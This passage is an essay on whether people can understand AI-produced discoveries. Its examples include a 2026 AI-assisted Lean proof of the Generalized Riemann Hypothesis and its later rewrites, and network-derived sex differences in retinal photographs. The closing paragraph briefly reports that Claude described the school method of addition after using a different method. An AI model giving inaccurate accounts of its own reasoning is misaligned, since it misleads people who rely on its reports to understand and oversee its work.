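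Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than in an ordinary paper. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that it consists of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) points out that this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. A version in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge considered it unreadable.

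Checking the proof took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checking programs accept it. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming the usual foundations of mathematics are sound. So mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true before anyone could explain why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and prominent Lean user, as saying at the time, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

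Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the original proof. The rest builds the tools for it, including established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Volunteers who tried to delete unused code could remove only about 8%. But on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite that was less than 0.5% of the original length.

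| Date in 2026 | Version | Length | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Original Lean proof | About 17 million lines | Nearly all explanation |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's draft guide, second version | 265 pages | Proofs of 13 hypotheses it relies on |
| 25 November | Sernau's compact Lean proof | About 76,000 lines | Most explanation |
| 25 November | Sernau's readable Lean proof | About 300,000 lines | Nothing needed for the proof |
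| Late November | Liu's written proof | – | Nothing, according to Liu |
| 2 December | Holtz's short derivation | – | The key arithmetic bound |

Jay estimates that the compact version would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. People attempt proofs of about a thousand pages without AI. On the day Alpöge released the proof, another mathematician announced a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, readers using AI models reported problems in that draft within hours.

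The written accounts are also getting closer to something mathematicians can study. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) follows Sernau's arrangement and relies only on results from the existing literature, without referring to the Lean code. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis but does not prove the arithmetic bound it depends on. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians came to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne explain the proof in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

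### Familiar tools on an unfamiliar scale

In outline, the proof has three parts, which *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) sets out as follows:

1. The proof considers a weighted sum over the primes up to x, after subtracting the value one would expect. On suitable long stretches of numbers, combinations of such sums never rise much above √x.
2. A zero with a real part greater than ½ would eventually push the sum higher than that. If the real part were 0.6, for example, the sum would swing about as far as x⁰·⁶. For x = 10²⁰ that is 10¹², a hundred times larger than √x. No such zero can therefore exist.
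3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line where the real part is ½. If there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

The second and third parts use well-understood methods, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. The proof gets the bound from theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Number theorists already used theta lifts, but for a sum over the primes up to x, this proof chains together about √x of them, which is about a million when x is a trillion. People can still reason about such a chain, because a proof can treat a repeated step in general terms without writing out each repetition. The overall approach descends from one Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a simpler relative of the hypothesis.

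On the day of the release, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof seemed to draw on the full power of modern number theory and geometry. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Both describe familiar tools. In March, Tao had said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The early accounts fit the second possibility better, but it is too soon to rule out the first.

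The other major results show a similar pattern. In September Tao (2026) described AI-assisted work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster on the equations of fluid flow. The work extended a known approach in which mathematicians build a flow by adding ever finer ripples, and the larger motion amplifies each ripple until the ripple takes over. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao by phone. According to Tao, Alpöge and Buckmaster's later proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with friction, also followed a route that experts had expected. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Tim Gowers said that OpenAI's model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove a conjecture about distances between points.

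However, recognising the tools is much easier than understanding how they fit together. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's own outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, collects other reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł said the proof doesn't answer the question why. Andrew Granville called the release garbled, and Brian Conrad thought it outrageous that Alpöge had published a proof without fully understanding it. Aaronson expects it will take years to extract the ideas. These mathematicians were responding to the original release, before Sernau's rewrite, and several of their complaints are about how Alpöge presented the proof.

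De Toffoli and Duede make a broader objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof has special authority because anyone can, in principle, go through it without having to trust anybody else. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines. They think a proof should contain ideas that people can share and build on, so a computer check alone isn't enough. This describes well what mathematicians want from a proof, but Sernau's and Liu's versions are already closer to it, and no one has given a reason why the process should stop there. People do not yet fully understand the proof, but they have made far more progress in two weeks than one would expect if its reasoning were alien to them.

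The simplification depended heavily on AI. Sernau's team used Claude, and Rubinstein wrote the guide with the help of three AI systems. This doesn't make the explanations less useful to readers, but it means people may need AI to explain the results it finds.

### Why a conference now asks for videos

The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, no longer assumes that people understand the papers they submit. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), it says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under its experimental rules, each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and name their authors, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

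The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and to test how well the candidate understands them. Hexagon, a new site for mathematical papers, asks contributors how much of their own paper they understand, according to Quanta Magazine.

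These rules are evidence that people now often produce results without understanding them, but poor evidence that the results are beyond human understanding. An author may not understand a paper because an AI wrote it yesterday and the author hasn't studied it yet. The committee evidently expects that authors can explain their work if they try, since otherwise requiring a video would exclude the results the committee wants.

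Explanation could still fall far behind discovery. Tao (2026) worried in September that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances, because mathematicians learn a great deal from working towards a solution. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving people academic credit for a "motivated explanation", like the credit traditionally given for a new proof. This would help if too few people are trying to understand the results, but not if the results are beyond what people can understand.

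### Teaching eye doctors what a network saw

The mathematical results were at least written in a language people had invented. Image-recognition networks are a harder test, because they learn from examples and give an answer without an argument. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that men's and women's retinas looked different.

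Edward Korot and colleagues (2021) later reproduced the result, though less impressively, with another network trained on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large medical database. It identified the person's sex correctly in 86.5% of test photographs from the same source but in only 78.6% of 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Among the hospital photographs, accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% for eyes with disease in the fovea, the spot responsible for sharp vision. This difference suggested that part of the signal was in the fovea.

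If Towell's account is right, the pattern should be spread across the whole photograph and disappear when anyone looks at the parts. Indu Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) tested something close to this with a network that judges small patches of the photograph separately and averages the results. It did about as well as a network that processes the whole photograph. Most of the evidence came from patches around the fovea and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The network had detected something that doctors had missed, without having to relate distant parts of the photograph.

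Parsa Delavari and colleagues (2023) then tried to turn the signal into features that people could measure. They trained a network to recognise sex, studied images that highlight which areas influenced its answers, and listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Nine appeared in a second set of photographs, and five of those nine appeared again in a third. The third set was important because testing so many differences on one set could easily produce a false finding by chance. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total and had more branches and more branching points. They also covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

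The researchers then taught these features to 26 eye doctors. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance or than a group of non-experts. Afterwards they did significantly better, and the improvement was large compared with the differences between individual doctors. This does not show that they matched the network, and the five features may account for only part of what it uses. But the study shows that doctors can learn to see a signal that no doctor had noticed. The doctors grasped part of what a network had learned, as did the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero and the researchers who found recognisable features in protein networks.

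### Arguments that some things will stay out of reach

None of these cases can show that people will always succeed. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued for a permanent limit in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that theory. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the theory of electrons, and McGinn thinks ours is closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He argues that we can't find this property by looking inward, because we find only our experiences, or by examining the brain, because we find only cells and chemicals and can infer only more things of that sort. Contrary to what Deutsch supposes, the property could be an ordinary part of nature even if we have no way to conceive of it.

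The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that monkeys don't understand the question about electrons either, whereas we understand the questions that McGinn says we can't answer. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a mind might be able to state a question whose answer is too difficult for it. AI has so far produced no clear case of the closure McGinn describes. For example, people stated the problem of protein structure long before machines solved it, and the answer came in terms that people already used.

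David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, raises the possibility that there are questions we can't even state, which Dennett's reply doesn't address. In *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* (2022), he points out that all our mathematics and science is written as finite strings of symbols, and asks whether this reflects the world or only the way our minds work. The AI proofs of 2026 can't be evidence either way, because they are also finite strings of symbols, about conjectures that people had written down. An AI that learned from human text may also share any blind spots in that text.

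In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that computational irreducibility limits machines as well as people. An irreducible process has no shortcut to its outcome. Rule 110, a simple program that repeatedly updates a row of cells, is apparently one example. Wolfram trained a 59-layer network on 32 million examples from a similar program. The network could predict the cells' behaviour where it was regular, but got the details wrong where it was complicated. A larger network might do better. But if a process has no shortcut, no intelligence can find one, and a person running the right program would get the answer as surely as any AI. Irreducibility therefore doesn't put people at a disadvantage.

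Wolfram thinks science succeeds because even irreducible systems have aspects that people can predict with little effort. AI could find many of these before people do. Step 7 depends on whether people could then learn them, and irreducibility does not rule that out.

In *The Legibility Problem* (Asimov Press, 2026), the biologist Matthew Carter expects that AI systems will eventually do science with one another, using concepts that don't correspond to ours. He worries that their discoveries could be correct but useless to us, because no laboratory or regulator would know what to do with them. He calls for systems built to explain discoveries instead of making them. The essay gives no example of a discovery that people failed to use because they couldn't understand it. One of its own examples shows that people can use a discovery without fully understanding it, since millions take metformin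 for diabetes although researchers still don't fully know how it works.

Carter's worry applies even if people could understand any single result a machine produces. If machines produce a thousand results in the time it takes people to understand one, most will remain unexplained. This shortage of time may be a more serious problem than any permanent limit on what people can understand.

### Short explanations of results found the long way

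The first argument for a result is often much longer than it needs to be. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, but it had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824. In the 1940s André Weil used deep methods from geometry to prove the simpler relative of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Stepanov later proved by elementary means. A long computer search can also produce a short result. Wolfram had a computer try possible axioms one by one until it found a single axiom, using only six operations, from which all of elementary logic follows.

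Not every long proof shrinks like this. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, originally took well over 10,000 journal pages to prove, and the proof is still thousands of pages long after decades of work to shorten it. Nobody knows whether the triples result has a short proof.

Some true statements have no short proof in a given formal system. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel showed how to write a statement that amounts to "This statement has no proof shorter than a billion pages." If it did have such a proof, the system would have proved something false. So if the system is reliable, the statement is true and every proof of it is at least a billion pages long. A proof does exist, because one could go through all the shorter texts and confirm that none of them works. Yet a reader can understand why the statement is true from the few sentences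 above, because they describe the system from outside. The length of a formal proof therefore doesn't determine how hard a result is to understand.

### What a closed result would look like

Suppose an AI produced a theory of ageing that correctly predicted the effects of every new combination of drugs. Other AI systems could read the theory and use it to design treatments, but the best biologists, even after years of teaching and with every other tool they wanted, could not predict any new case better than before. This theory would be a good candidate for a result that people cannot follow. We would know it was right because its predictions came true, and we would know there was something in it to understand because other AI systems could learn it and apply it to new problems.

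Chess databases meet only the first of these conditions. They list perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves that make no sense even to grandmasters. But a computer found these moves by working through all the positions, and there may be no reason behind them to grasp. To find a closed result, researchers would need to teach the same thing to machines and people and see that only the machines learned it. When Schut and colleagues tried something similar with AlphaZero's concepts, the grandmasters improved too.

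Even if such a result existed, it would be very hard to distinguish from one that people had not understood yet. On 24 November a mathematician could reasonably have said that no human would ever read a complete proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The next day, a proof appeared that was less than a two-hundredth as long as the earlier one. People waited 25 years for Abel's six-page proof. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) says that the lack of a known shortcut usually does not mean that none exists.

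There is also no general way to prove that no short description exists. A program a few thousand characters long could search through all valid proofs until it found one showing that no program shorter than a million characters can print a particular text, and then print that text. But the program is itself far shorter than a million characters, so the proof would be wrong. Valid proofs of this kind therefore can't exist, even though almost all very long texts lack a short description. If AlphaFold's millions of learned numbers had no summary that a person could read, researchers might never be able to prove it.

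People could also make the opposite mistake of thinking they understood a closed result when they had only learned a simple story about it. An AI's explanation might be such a story, as when Claude described the school method of addition after using a different one. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense would not reveal this mistake. Delavari and colleagues used a better test when they gave the doctors new photographs and counted how many the doctors got right.
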